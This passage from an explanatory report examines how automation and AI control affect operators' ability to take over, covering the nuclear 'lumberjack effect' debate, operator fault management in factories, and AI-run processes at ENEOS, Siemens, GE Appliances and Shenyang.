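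In each scenario the crew began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor. Over about half an hour, 16 small pilot valves opened and closed. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure stopped because the conditions for its next step were not met, and the crew was supposed to close the block valve, a second valve in the same line. Then a disturbance such as a leak or an electrical fault made the plant open its relief valves again. If the crew did not close the block valve quickly, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would drop rapidly. Later the reactor shut down automatically and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again.

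The crews' response times, performance and workload did not differ significantly between degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

### Objections to the nuclear experiment

Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Human Factors* with five objections. They thought the experiment had tested the wrong failure. The valve broke, but the automated procedure never gave wrong advice or became unavailable when the crew needed it. An aid for handling faults should, if anything, help people handle them better as long as the aid itself works.

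They also objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, and so could not compare the gain in normal work with the loss after a failure. This limits the experiment as a test of a trade-off, but it matters less for the prediction that takeover gets worse, which can be tested without measuring routine work.

The small number of crews is a more serious problem. With eight crews each working under two conditions, a standard test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate loss that would matter in a real plant. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that the enlarged analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect, and they still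 found none (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). That chance depends on the size of effect assumed, but the new data make a large harm unlikely, at least for this kind of fault.

The rise in situation awareness is the least secure result. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. To take over, an operator needs to know whether it is open, and that knowledge is situation awareness as defined here. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has a well-validated measure for process control, and that stopping a realistic scenario to question the crew would disturb the work. They also noted that the meta-analysis had counted people's errors as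 signs of low situation awareness. These points are fair, but ratings of importance still don't measure what the crews knew about the state of the plant.

The last objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own reports. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, crews reported more difficulty with being out of the loop and poorer cooperation with the automation as it increased, and both trends were statistically clear. Wickens and colleagues took this as support for the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the system or a dislike of automation. The work may also have felt harder to the operators even though they did it equally well, perhaps with more effort. Measuring only the outcome would not show that effort, but the crews did not rate their workload higher.

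### What counts as a failure of automation

Researchers debated at length in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* whether the stuck valve was the right failure to test. The debate began with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), in which Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Most experiments switch the automation off or make it give a wrong answer for no reason that a participant could discover. In real accidents, the automation often works as designed but receives false information from a broken sensor or meets conditions its designers did not plan for. Skraaning and Jamieson called these *systemic* failures and drew their examples from aviation.

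The misreported valve at Milford Haven was a systemic failure, a kind that experiments seldom include. Two commentators classified 93 automation failures from research on automated driving and found that only two studies had used a systemic one.

In one of the 15 commentaries, Endsley agreed that the stuck valve was a representative kind of automation failure, rejecting the first objection from Wickens and colleagues. She accepted their other objections and added some of her own. She argued that crews would have expected another faulty valve after the first scenario and would no longer have been surprised, and that working through a checklist involves less continuous control than the tasks in which other researchers had found the largest harm. She also gave weight to real accidents, citing a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents, of which 58 per cent involved people who were out of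 the loop or had lost situation awareness. Like Strauch's cases, the list can't show how common such failures are, because it leaves out the flights on which pilots took over successfully.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that surprise had not worn off as Endsley supposed. Some crews never found the block-valve solution, and others found it in one scenario but were slow to use it in the next. They also corrected Endsley's argument that the result on situation awareness was doubtful because the confidence intervals of the four conditions overlapped. When the same people work under every condition, overlapping intervals do not show that a difference is unreliable.

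Her strongest point is that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, meaning more automation makes a poor takeover more likely but not certain. A few experiments that find no effect do not refute such a claim. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the model predicts an effect of automation in general. If its defenders explain each null result by the type of task, the quality of the display or the absence of competing work, those conditions belong in the model, and a designer needs to know them before using it.

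Another commentator raised a problem for both sides. Experimenters usually make the automation fail several times in a session. People often miss the first failure and catch later ones, so the average overstates how well they handle a first failure, which is the performance a plant depends on. The nuclear crews met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, whereas a crew in the yearly-fault example might meet one fault in five years. The exchange ended without agreement. Skraaning and Jamieson reported that the Halden researchers had begun testing how nuclear operators respond to systemic failures, which is the evidence the debate most lacks.

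### Can anyone rank a real plant?

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, a factory can apply it only if it can tell which of two designs has the higher degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found this difficult when they reanalysed an experiment from 1998. Process experts had sorted six realistic nuclear scenarios by how automated they were, and the researchers tried to reproduce the sorting from the simulator's records of what the automation had done. They counted the actions of controllers, safety systems and automatic sequences, measured how long these were active, and subtracted the operators' manual work. The calculations disagreed with each other and none matched the experts' sorting, and almost any ranking was possible depending on what the researchers counted.

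The same problem had come up outside nuclear power. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a working group on cockpit automation that reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. The group found that several airlines had based policies on fixed levels of automation and then dropped them, because pilots switch functions on and off independently. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

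Managers usually decide how far to automate a single function, such as whether the software that diagnoses a drifting chamber should also change the heater setting. With everything else the same, the design that also changes the setting clearly automates more. An overall degree of automation for a modern plant, with its hundreds of automatic functions, probably means little, but managers seldom have to rank whole plants.

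### Taking over in a factory

The evidence is strongest for factory failures in which software that has been making decisions suddenly stops or starts giving wrong answers. When a plant's scheduling software fails, for example, people must decide which lot each machine should process next. Their situation is fairly close to that in the laboratory experiments, because they have been receiving decisions instead of making them and probably won't know why the queue looks as it does.

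The nuclear experiment is the closer match to a factory when the equipment breaks but the automation keeps working, even though a factory is far simpler than a reactor. Most everyday exceptions, such as a drifting film, a jammed conveyor or a sticking valve, are probably of this kind.

For these, more automation may do the crew no harm, and it may help by carrying out routine steps while they think. Only a handful of small experiments support this.

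Almost no experiments cover the remaining case, in which the automation keeps acting on false readings from a faulty sensor. Judging from Milford Haven, this case may be the hardest, because people who take over see the same false readings. More automation could plausibly make the problem worse, since every later stage uses the same bad measurement, but nobody has shown this with professional crews.

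Manual control in a factory also differs from manual control in most of the experiments. Taking over a deposition chamber means diagnosing a fault, choosing a setting and deciding what to do with the wafers, because nobody can control the gas by hand, second by second. The experiments that measured how quickly or accurately people made decisions are therefore a better guide than those that measured how steadily they held a process on target.

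Unlike an operator, who falls out of the loop because the automation has been doing the work, an engineer who arrives from another part of the plant was never in it. Keeping the operator involved in decisions helps the engineer only if the operator can explain what has happened. At Toledo, nobody had told the night shift a vital fact about a closed valve, and a lower degree of automation would not have changed that. For an engineer, a clear record of what the automation did and which readings it acted on may matter more than the degree of automation.

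None of this is a reason for a plant to refuse automation that chooses actions. Suppose software recommends a remedy for each out-of-specification event, is right 99 times in 100, and saves the engineer ten minutes whenever it is right. Over 100 events it saves 990 minutes, or 16.5 hours. The firm is worse off only if the one wrong recommendation loses more than that, compared with handling the same event without the software. In general, if the software is wrong with probability *p*, the firm is worse off only if the extra loss from an error exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p* times the usual saving, which is 99 times at 1 per cent and 999 times at 0.1 per cent.

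A wrong heater setting falls well below that limit if someone catches it on the next wafer, but it could easily exceed the limit if it ruins several lots before anyone measures them. It can therefore make sense to let the same software act alone on one machine and restrict it to diagnosis on another, depending on how soon a measurement would reveal its mistake.

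## What happens when faults are frequent and operators may fix them

In her premises about skill and awareness, Bainbridge assumes that operators seldom have to intervene, but some automated lines stop several times an hour. Field studies of such lines show what operators learn from constant practice and what changes when a firm lets them fix the faults themselves.

### How often automated lines stop

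Norros (2004), in *Acting under uncertainty*, describes a Finnish factory's *flexible manufacturing system*, a group of computer-controlled machines with automatic handling and storage that can switch between making different parts. The system made toothed wheels for diesel engines, and two skilled operators ran it on each shift. It had four machining cells served by robots, a tempering plant, an automated store and a central computer.

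Eighteen months after the system settled into normal operation, Norros and her colleagues recorded every disturbance for 24 hours. They found about three an hour, and dealing with them took a quarter of the time.

The Finnish system's faults did not follow the bathtub-shaped curve that engineers often expect, in which faults are frequent when a system is new, rare for years and frequent again as it wears out. Design faults were still as common as during the 15 months of start-up, and many stops still had no known cause. Norros concluded that disturbances are more or less normal in a system this complex. Her evidence for this is limited, because she observed only one day, and the operators' logbooks from the start-up recorded each kind of fault only once. The total number of faults may have fallen a good deal before the researchers counted them.

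Some faults will probably persist, though. Norros (1996), in *System disturbances as springboard for development of operators' expertise*, argued that designers cannot foresee exactly how a system will have to work in use, and that foreseeing this gets harder as the system becomes more complex and flexible. A line that makes one product for years can gradually lose its faults, but one that keeps switching to new parts will presumably keep developing new faults.

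Sound figures for more recent lines are hard to find. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, cites a journal article reporting that robot cells (a robot and the equipment around it) ran for 87 minutes on average before stopping and were working 88 per cent of the time. These numbers imply an average stop of about 12 minutes and about five stops in an eight-hour shift. Something other than the robot, such as a conveyor or a sensor, caused four in five stops. Sickler was president of a company that sold monitoring software for robots, so he had a reason to emphasise stoppages, and the figures are at least seven years old.

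At three disturbances an hour, the Finnish system would have had 24 in a shift, while the juice-bottling plant that Müller and Oehm mentioned had fewer than one. Operators in automated factories therefore get widely differing amounts of practice, and only some wait months for something to do.

### Fixing faults or calling a specialist

Frequent faults give operators practice only if the firm lets them do the repairs. Under *specialist control*, operators run and monitor the machine and call an engineer or other specialist when something goes wrong. Under *operator control*, they deal with most problems themselves. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) studied operators of computer-controlled assembly machines as they changed from specialist control, then the more common arrangement, to operator control.

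Downtime fell, especially on the machines with the most variable problems. The operators also found the work more satisfying and felt less pressure, although they had more responsibility.

Operator control could reduce downtime in two ways. It could shorten each stop, because nobody waits for a specialist, or it could reduce the number of stops, because operators who deal with faults learn to prevent them. Suppose a line stops 20 times in an eight-hour shift, for six minutes each time, including four minutes of waiting, and so loses 120 minutes. If operators fix the faults as quickly as the specialist did, the line still stops 20 times but loses only 40 minutes. This gain should appear almost at once and then level off. If operators also learn to prevent eight of the stops, the loss falls to 24 minutes, but this further gain should take weeks or months to build up.

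The average length of a stop can mislead an analyst about which of these is happening. If a line has ten stops of two minutes and two of 30 minutes, it loses 80 minutes, or 6.7 minutes a stop. If operators learn to prevent five of the short ones, the line loses 70 minutes, but the average stop now lasts 10 minutes. Operators may seem to have become slower at fixing faults, even though they are preventing more of them. An analyst therefore needs the number of stops as well as their length.

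In 1991, Paul Jackson and Toby Wall, who had worked on the assembly-machine study, used its data to compare the two explanations. They found more support for learning to prevent faults than for quicker response.

Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992), in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, then found both effects on a robotics line, one after the other. They called their work a "serendipitous field study" because a new payment system had led operators to take more responsibility for managing faults. They had data for 101 shifts before the change and 127 after it. *Uptime*, the share of time in which the line was working, improved progressively. The first gains came from quicker responses, which shortened each stop, and later gains came from preventing faults. The researchers had predicted this order.

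Learning explains that sequence more easily than pay alone does. A bonus might make people hurry to restart a line from the first day, but it is less clear why it would reduce the number of faults only later. Still, the new payment system may have made the operators more willing to learn, in which case giving them the same authority without the money might have achieved less.

Other causes are also possible, since this was a single line and operators were not randomly assigned to fault management. Engineers may have improved the equipment during the same months, or the line may have been getting past its early troubles anyway. The 101 shifts before the change help with the second possibility, because a line that was already improving should have shown it then. They can't rule out something else that happened at about the same time as the new payment system.

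The 228 shifts are also weaker evidence than 228 independent observations would be, because the same people worked on the same machines and one worn part can cause a run of bad shifts. A firm with ten similar lines could get much better evidence by randomly choosing five to change to operator control first and comparing them with the other five.

Giving operators authority over faults is not always enough to improve performance. *Realizing the potential of empowerment* (2001) describes a firm that had given operators of complex machinery more responsibility for faults but had not seen the improvement it expected.

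The researchers traced the problem to a lack of feedback, so they began giving operators specific, timely information about the faults that operators could correct. Calls to engineers then fell progressively, and the machines were in use more of the time.

The operators in *Realizing the potential of empowerment* reported no change in motivation, but said they shared more knowledge and were less likely to make expensive mistakes. This supports the view that operator control works mainly through learning, and makes it less likely that the gains on the robotics line came only from people trying harder for more money. Members of the same British research group worked on these studies, so other researchers still need to repeat them.

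Not all firms have adopted operator control. Wall, Wood and Leach, in a chapter of Cooper and Robertson's *International Review of Industrial and Organizational Psychology* (2004), discuss a survey of 564 British manufacturers. It found that 72 per cent had tried some form of *empowerment*, meaning they had moved decisions down the hierarchy. Only 23 per cent used it extensively, though that share nearly doubled over the next four years. The term covers much more than fixing machines, so the share of firms that let operators manage faults could be quite different.

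### One fault, thirteen times

A night shift at the Finnish factory shows how operators learn from a repeated fault. At 10:33 p.m. a robot placed a workpiece badly on the mandrel, the part that holds it for machining, and the machine stopped. An operator removed the piece, reset the machine and corrected the robot's record of where things were. This took two minutes, and he did not look for a cause. The fault happened four more times in the next 45 minutes, and he dealt with it the same way.

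When the fault occurred for the sixth time, at 11:36, both operators went to the machine and discussed what might be wrong. They suspected a sensor that had moved out of place. One of them adjusted it, but the fault came back at 12:30. He then changed the program slightly to alter the robot's path. This caused a new fault at 1:10, when a piece slipped out of the robot's grip. After further adjustments he examined the mandrel, decided that a rough edge was catching the pieces, and sanded it down. That seemed to work until 3:30.

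By then the fault had occurred 13 times. The operator went back to the robot's program, spent half an hour on it, and finished at 4:24. In total, he had worked on the fault for an hour and 23 minutes over nearly six hours. It did not return during the next ten hours of observation.

The operator could reject two wrong diagnoses in one night because the fault came back about every 25 minutes on average. If it occurred at random at that rate, the chance of going 75 minutes without it would be only about 5 per cent, so a gap that long would have been fairly good evidence that a repair had worked. In general, an operator needs to wait about three times the average gap between faults to be this confident. For a fault that occurs once a year, that means waiting three years. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be a 37 per cent chance of the first year passing without the fault.

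An operator who meets a fault only once in several years also has almost no way to find out whether the last diagnosis was correct.

Frequent faults do not guarantee learning, though. Norros found that operators dealt with 67 per cent of disturbances by routine, without looking for a cause, and diagnosed a cause in the rest. The share of available time that individual operators spent on disturbances ranged from zero to 47 per cent, although the firm had intended them all to have the same skills and duties. Production needs had prevented the planned rotation between jobs, so the differences in expertise grew.

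Norros distinguished five ways an operator can respond to a disturbance. Some operators leave it to others, and some clear it by routine. Others look for the cause and change something privately, as the night-shift operator did when he altered the program. If the firm supports it, operators can work with colleagues and engineers to improve the system within its existing design, or help change the design itself.

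These responses matter for the next shift as well as for the operator's own learning. An operator who makes a private repair can solve the problem but leave the designers unaware of it, and can cause new faults that nobody else understands, as the dropped workpiece showed. Sickler describes the same danger in robot cells, where maintenance staff change a program to compensate for equipment that has moved and sometimes create a chronic fault. Operators who are allowed to change a program therefore need to record what they changed and why. Otherwise the person who takes over later will be out of the loop in a new way, because the machine will no longer behave as its documentation describes.

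Kuivanen (1996), in *Disturbance control in flexible manufacturing*, considers disturbance-free production an ideal that factories cannot reach in practice, and proposes using feedback from disturbances to redefine the system. At the Finnish factory, operators described 16 improvements they had been working on. Two challenged the original design, including one to remove bottlenecks by redesigning the central control system. Management did not act on them, and the firm later moved the engineer who had been the foreman to another job, which left even less opportunity for such work.

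That case fits the wider conclusion of Hyötyläinen (1998), in *Implementation of technical change as organizational problem-solving process*. He studied how two companies introduced three flexible manufacturing systems. The results depended most on how the work was organised, including the roles of operators and support staff, how they cooperated and what managers did.

Hyötyläinen, Kuivanen and Norros belonged to one research group, so their findings don't independently confirm one another. They also took part in the changes they studied. At the factory that made the toothed wheels, the researchers trained the operators with models of the production system, which may have made them better at diagnosis than operators elsewhere. Their work is good evidence that operators can learn from disturbances and propose redesigns, but it doesn't show how often they do so in factories without researchers.

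### When the small faults disappear

When operators prevent faults or engineers improve the machine, operators get less practice at handling faults. Nilsson's *Handling the unexpected*, a case study at a chemical company, warns that automating process control can make it harder for operators to learn to handle disturbances. Nilsson looked for a way to make up for this with computer-supported learning based on recurring production problems.

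For most factory lines, the harm from lost practice is probably much smaller than the gain from fewer stops. A robot cell that is scheduled to run 6,000 hours a year and stops as often as Sickler's figures suggest loses about 720 hours a year to stops, so halving their number would save about 360. If the crews then had less practice and took 24 hours instead of eight to fix one serious fault a year, the line would lose 16 of those hours and still gain about 344.

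The assumption that crews would become so much worse also favors the opposing argument. With five stops a shift and 220 shifts a year, each crew deals with about 1,100 stops a year. Halving that number still leaves 550, which is more than enough to stay familiar with the machine. Laboratory studies find a large loss of skill after gaps of around six months, and stops would have to become several hundred times rarer before a crew went that long between them.

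The effect on operators' skill depends on which faults engineers remove. A crew may clear jams every day but never read the robot's program, because engineers have removed the only fault that required it. The night-shift operator practised diagnosis because nobody had told him the cause. Operators would probably lose little skill if engineers removed the two-thirds of disturbances that operators cleared by routine, since those stops taught them little. The remaining third matter more, and a firm can keep some of the learning they provide by having operators help find the cause before an engineer removes it.

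Uptime records can't show whether operators have become worse at handling rare faults. The 228 shifts on the robotics line covered between 11 weeks and 11 months, depending on how many shifts the line ran each day, and a fault that occurs once in five years probably would not have happened in that time. Operator control could improve uptime for years while the crew's ability to deal with such a fault declined, or it could improve both. Finding out which would require a simulator or a staged exercise as well as the factory's records.

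In a plant where a mishandled fault can kill people or destroy equipment, 360 hours of extra production may not justify even a small increase in that risk. But leaving small faults in place would be a poor way to keep the crew in practice, because each disturbance carries some danger, as the shaking valve at Toledo did. Such a plant has good reason to remove every fault it can and give its operators practice elsewhere.

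## When the controller is an AI system

Most of the studies so far examined automation that followed rules its designers had written. In an *AI-managed factory*, a learning or reasoning system makes some of the control, scheduling or diagnostic decisions that people or fixed rules used to make. Bainbridge assumed that designers automate what they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. A learning system can do a task that nobody has managed to specify, so it changes both the work left for people and the ways they can check the machine.

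Most published accounts of such factories come from the companies that run them, their suppliers, and journalists who interview the managers. These accounts are good evidence of which decisions a firm has handed over to the AI system, but much weaker evidence of how well its staff would cope if that system failed.

### Which decisions AI makes

The best-documented case of AI controlling a process directly is at Yokkaichi in Japan, where the chemical company ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers already ran most of the process, but they could not keep the liquid in the column steady while making the most of waste heat. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by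 Yokogawa, which supplied the AI.

Yokogawa's system uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward which ones work well. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the program there, so that its early mistakes would not affect the real column. They checked its valve movements and trained it further if these were hard to explain or did not clearly save energy. For the next six months, operators read the program's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. After that, the program controlled the valves itself. Fixed rules limit what it can do, the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns still work, and operators can switch it off.

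Early in 2022 the program ran the column for 35 days without an operator taking over. Yokogawa (2023) reported that over about a year it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control to hold the liquid level, and that operators no longer had to enter settings. Control Global reports that it has gone more than four years without a problem caused by the model. All these figures come from the two companies, which describe a lighter workload but do not give the number of operators before or after. The AI system controls only two valves on one column.

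At Siemens' electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, an AI system proposes production plans and a person decides. In January 2026 Siemens and NVIDIA said they aimed to build the world's first "fully AI-driven, adaptive manufacturing sites", starting with this factory. The system they showed in October was more modest. When new orders arrive, an *AI agent* (a program that carries out several steps towards a goal without a person directing each one) drafts alternative plans and shows planners the likely effects of each. According to Siemens, the factory then tests the proposals on a *digital twin*, a simulation of the whole plant, before using them.

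The German news agency dpa reports in *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen* (2026) that a person ultimately settles the plan in dialogue with the agents. Alexander Levi writes in *The final decision rests with a person*, a commentary in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, that a fully autonomous factory is still a goal. The Erlangen site employs about 1,000 people, but Siemens doesn't say how many of them plan production. It says the new planning could save "up to" 20 per cent, which is a maximum rather than an average.

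GE Appliances uses AI mainly to find faults. NPR's *'It can outthink me'* (2026) describes its factory in LaFayette, Georgia, where cameras watch the assembly of ovens and cooktops. If a camera detects an anomaly, such as the wrong gasket, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music to call people over. Managers also receive AI-generated reports that list problems and suggest remedies. A report might warn that a motor is running hot, so that the plant can schedule a repair before the motor fails. People still make the repairs. The company recently added 600 jobs in Georgia in an expansion, but the article does not give the number of people a line needs. Its reporter visited the factory, but the claims about savings come from managers.

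China's unattended factories are harder to assess because the detailed accounts come from state media. *Visiting a "Dark Factory"* (People's Daily Online, Japanese edition, 2026) describes a workshop at Shenyang Machine Tool at ten at night, where more than ten large machining centres are running, driverless vehicles bring them parts, and hardly anyone is in sight. A manager says that one person used to look after at most two machines and load them by hand. The article does not give the number of people on call that night or the reasons they would be called. The AI it describes in the workshop detects fire and smoking, so the machining may run on conventional automation. At an ore-processing plant owned by the Ansteel group, staff control production from a centre two kilometres away.

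Unattended running seems to succeed mostly where the product rarely changes. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026), an overview of published research, finds the convincing results in machining cells that make one part for weeks. A change in the product mix, or a single fixture that drifts out of position, still causes trouble. Singh also notes that many digital twins only report sensor measurements and cannot act on the equipment, so someone has to be on duty in the building to read them.

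| Factory | What AI does | What people still do | Number of people | Who makes the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Sets two valves on one column | Respond to alarms, switch off the AI if necessary, run the rest of the plant | No figure | The two companies |
| Siemens, Erlangen | Proposes production plans, helps to inspect circuit boards | Choose the plan | About 1,000 on the whole site | Siemens, and journalists reporting its statements |
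| GE Appliances, Georgia | Detects assembly errors, stops the line, suggests remedies | Find and repair the fault | No figure for a line, 600 jobs added in the state | Managers, and a reporter who visited |
| Shenyang Machine Tool | Detects fire and smoking | Not described for the night shift | Hardly anyone on the floor at 10 p.m. | Chinese state media |

The AI acts alone at Yokkaichi, where a bad valve setting shows up in the column's liquid level, but a person makes the final decision at Erlangen, where a bad plan might not cause trouble for days. The firms may have had other reasons for this difference, but it fits the earlier point that software can safely act alone where a measurement soon reveals its mistakes.

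### Errors that look like normal operation

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. AI systems often don't, because they can keep producing reasonable-looking actions from false information. The Swedish research institute RISE tested this with a simulated sawmill, as the trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reports in *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent discovered the faulty sensor"). AI agents monitored a timber-drying kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within set limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the AI models noticed, no alarm sounded and the simulated timber was damaged.

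A controller can cause this kind of damage while its screen shows every reading on target. If the sensor drifts and reads too wet, a controller that holds the reading on target will over-dry the timber. The misreported valve at Milford Haven was the same sort of failure.

The kiln test used a simulation, and the magazine reports no comparison with human operators, who might also have missed the drift. The test is still useful evidence, because a slowly drifting sensor is an ordinary fault and every model that RISE tried missed it. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, said that an agent's performance is limited by what its tools let it see. RISE is therefore working on ways to give agents the context of each measurement, such as where the sensor is and what values are plausible there. A temperature of 50 degrees may be normal in a kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system.

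A capable controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as ordinary controllers do with a fouled heater. Yokogawa reports that its program kept the column stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C over the year. Such a controller could presumably also compensate for a slowly failing valve for a long time. An operator who adjusted the valves by hand every 15 minutes might have noticed that they needed larger adjustments than a month before. Now somebody has to look for that trend in the records, or an engineer has to set an alarm for it.

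Language models add another difficulty because, when asked for a diagnosis, they will usually supply one whether or not the evidence supports it. The automated procedure in the nuclear experiment, by contrast, stopped when the valve failed, so the crew knew that something was wrong. The chip maker Wolfspeed has an AI agent that helps engineers diagnose broken equipment. The company's leaders know that such models can give completely confident but wrong accounts of a factory's circumstances, according to *IA na indústria*, a marketing article by Snowflake, whose software Wolfspeed uses.

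On the other hand, cameras and software do not show the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found in people. A camera inspects every oven the same way at the start and end of a shift, and flags a wrong gasket that a bored inspector might have missed. Bainbridge's objection that someone must notice when the alarm system fails still applies, but fewer faults depend on a person's attention.

The cameras will sometimes be wrong, and false alarms cost more when they stop the line. Bill Good, GE Appliances' vice-president of manufacturing, told NPR that a stopped line costs $300 to $500 a minute. Suppose a line makes 480 ovens a shift, the cameras wrongly stop it for one good oven in a hundred, and each stop lasts two minutes. The roughly five false stops would cost about $2,900 to $4,800 a shift. That gives the firm a strong reason to make the cameras less sensitive, though they would then miss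 more real faults. The article gives no error rates, so it is unclear how GE Appliances has settled this trade-off.

At Erlangen, AI also generates realistic images of good and faulty circuit boards, so that engineers can train the inspection cameras before the first real board exists. dpa reports that training the cameras by hand used to take several hours each time and stopped production. But a camera trained on generated images may do badly on a kind of defect that nobody thought to generate. People, or a later test of whether the board works, still have to catch such defects.

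### Checking decisions that people cannot trace

Bainbridge thought that an operator could not properly check a computer that decides better than a person. The operators at Yokkaichi faced this problem during the 35-day trial. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had run the column by hand until then and had spent six months reviewing the program's recommendations, yet they could not tell from the valve movements alone whether the program was making a clever adjustment or a mistake.

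The operators didn't need to understand each of the program's movements because they could see the liquid level, which the program had to keep within 5 per cent of the target. If the level stayed there and the product met its specification, the unfamiliar movements were at least good enough. Bainbridge recommended checking a system by its effects in this way, and it works here because the effects are measurable and the operators have a known safe state to return to. One staff member says that people can learn new techniques by watching the program.

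A production plan is harder to check by its effects. The digital twin helps by estimating those effects beforehand, but if the twin and the AI agent use the same wrong information, a bad plan can pass both.

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 proposed plans are bad. In 15 of them the agent has weighed the options poorly, and in the other five it has relied on a false record, such as one listing materials that the warehouse does not have. If the twin catches 90 per cent of the poorly weighed plans and none of those based on false records, six or seven bad plans remain, about three-quarters of them based on false records. A human planner adds most by knowing things that are missing from the data, such as a delivery being stuck at the border, and much less by repeating the comparison that the twin has already made.

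The person who decides at Erlangen also starts from plans that the agent has drafted. Earlier planners weighed capacity, materials and delivery dates themselves, relying on experience. If today's planners lose situation awareness as Endsley and Kiris's students did, they may lose some of the knowledge they need for decisions they still have the formal authority to make. Nobody appears to have tested this at Erlangen or in a comparable factory.

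### Behaviour that changes with a new version

Operators also need to know how the automation usually behaves, because an unusual action is often the first sign of trouble. When a controller that follows fixed rules is changed, an engineer can state which rule is different. Retraining a learned model can alter its behaviour in many situations at once, and the engineer may not know which ones until they occur. Some of what the operators know is then out of date, although the process and the screens look the same.

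The staff at Yokkaichi have already been through one such change, when a new version of the model took over in April 2022 after the trial and a maintenance shutdown. In the interviews, they say that they are building another version and can go back to the current one if the new one does not work. This is a sensible precaution, but it only helps if somebody notices when the new version is worse.

Yokogawa's accounts of the change seem to conflict. Its 2023 press release presents the model's ability to stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown as a strength. The later page reports that a new version started work after the shutdown. These could both be true if, for example, the old model would still have worked but the engineers had a better one ready. But it is then unclear how much of the four-year record belongs to the model now in use.

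The length of the record matters because problems are rare. If they occur independently and at a steady average rate, four years without one is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate as high as 0.75 a year, since e^(−0.75 × 4) is about 0.05. The record therefore rules out monthly problems, but not one every 16 months on average. If the present version had run for only two of the four years, the limit would double to 1.5 a year, or one every eight months. One interviewee rates the program's reliability at "100%", which a record of this length cannot establish.

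A firm that replaces its model every year never builds up a long record for any version. Diagnostic assistants may change even more often if they run on a supplier's language model. Controlled tests before each release can make up for some of the missing record, and ENEOS Materials has the simulator to run them. No published factory study seems to have measured how operators respond when a learned controller changes version.

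### Fewer exceptions, and harder ones

Process control software leaves exceptions to people, but an AI system that can reason may resolve many of them. People are then left with the exceptions it cannot resolve and those it resolves wrongly.

Suppose a factory's engineers deal with 200 exceptions a month. They recognise 190 at once, and the other ten need diagnosis. If an AI system resolves 95 per cent of the familiar ones and half of the difficult ones, about ten familiar and five difficult exceptions remain. The engineers have far less to do, but about a third of the remaining exceptions are difficult, compared with a twentieth before.

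Whether the engineers also lose their skill depends on how good the AI system is. If five engineers share the five difficult cases equally, each handles one a month, which is probably enough practice, since skill-decay research finds large losses only after gaps of several months. If the AI system resolves 99 per cent of the difficult cases, the factory has one left every ten months and each engineer handles one about every four years. The better system does far less harm in total, but the engineers are much less prepared for its failures. Bainbridge's irony therefore applies to diagnosis as well as control.

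The remaining cases may also come with a wrong explanation. An engineer called to a stopped chamber because of a control chart reading has no theory to start with. If an AI system has already tried two remedies, the engineer also has to find out what it changed and resist its diagnosis if it is wrong. Experiments on *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, suggest that resisting a wrong diagnosis is difficult.

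The operators at Yokkaichi have lost a great deal of practice, because the program now does the 96 rounds of adjustment a day, about 35,000 a year, that people used to do. If it stops, the plant returns to conventional control, and somebody presumably has to adjust the two valves again. Holding a level steady is a continuous skill, which people keep comparatively well, so operators who did it for years may recover it quickly.

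Operators who joined after 2022 may never have controlled the real column by hand. ENEOS Materials says its industry is losing experienced staff to retirement, so the proportion of these operators will grow. Bainbridge's concern about the generation that never controlled the plant by hand therefore applies directly, although neither company has published a test of its operators' manual control. The companies could run one cheaply by having operators take over the simulated column on which the engineers trained the program.

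Situation awareness is harder to judge. Operators used to have to look at the column every 15 minutes to adjust the valves, and now they don't. But they have more time for the rest of the plant, and Yokogawa says they are under less mental stress. A crew could easily know less about the column and more about everything else. Outside factories, the nearest evidence on experienced staff is the Polish colonoscopy study, which could not distinguish lost skill from changed search habits.

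### AI as an aid to diagnosis

When an experienced operator is leaving anyway, the fair comparison is between a newcomer with AI and a newcomer without it. The gloomier predictions instead compare an operator who has AI with an experienced one who doesn't, but many factories can no longer choose the experienced one. The Business Times' *Manufacturing's black art is retiring*, an opinion article from Singapore, reports that some manufacturers need two or three engineers to replace one veteran and still cannot be sure of doing the job as well.

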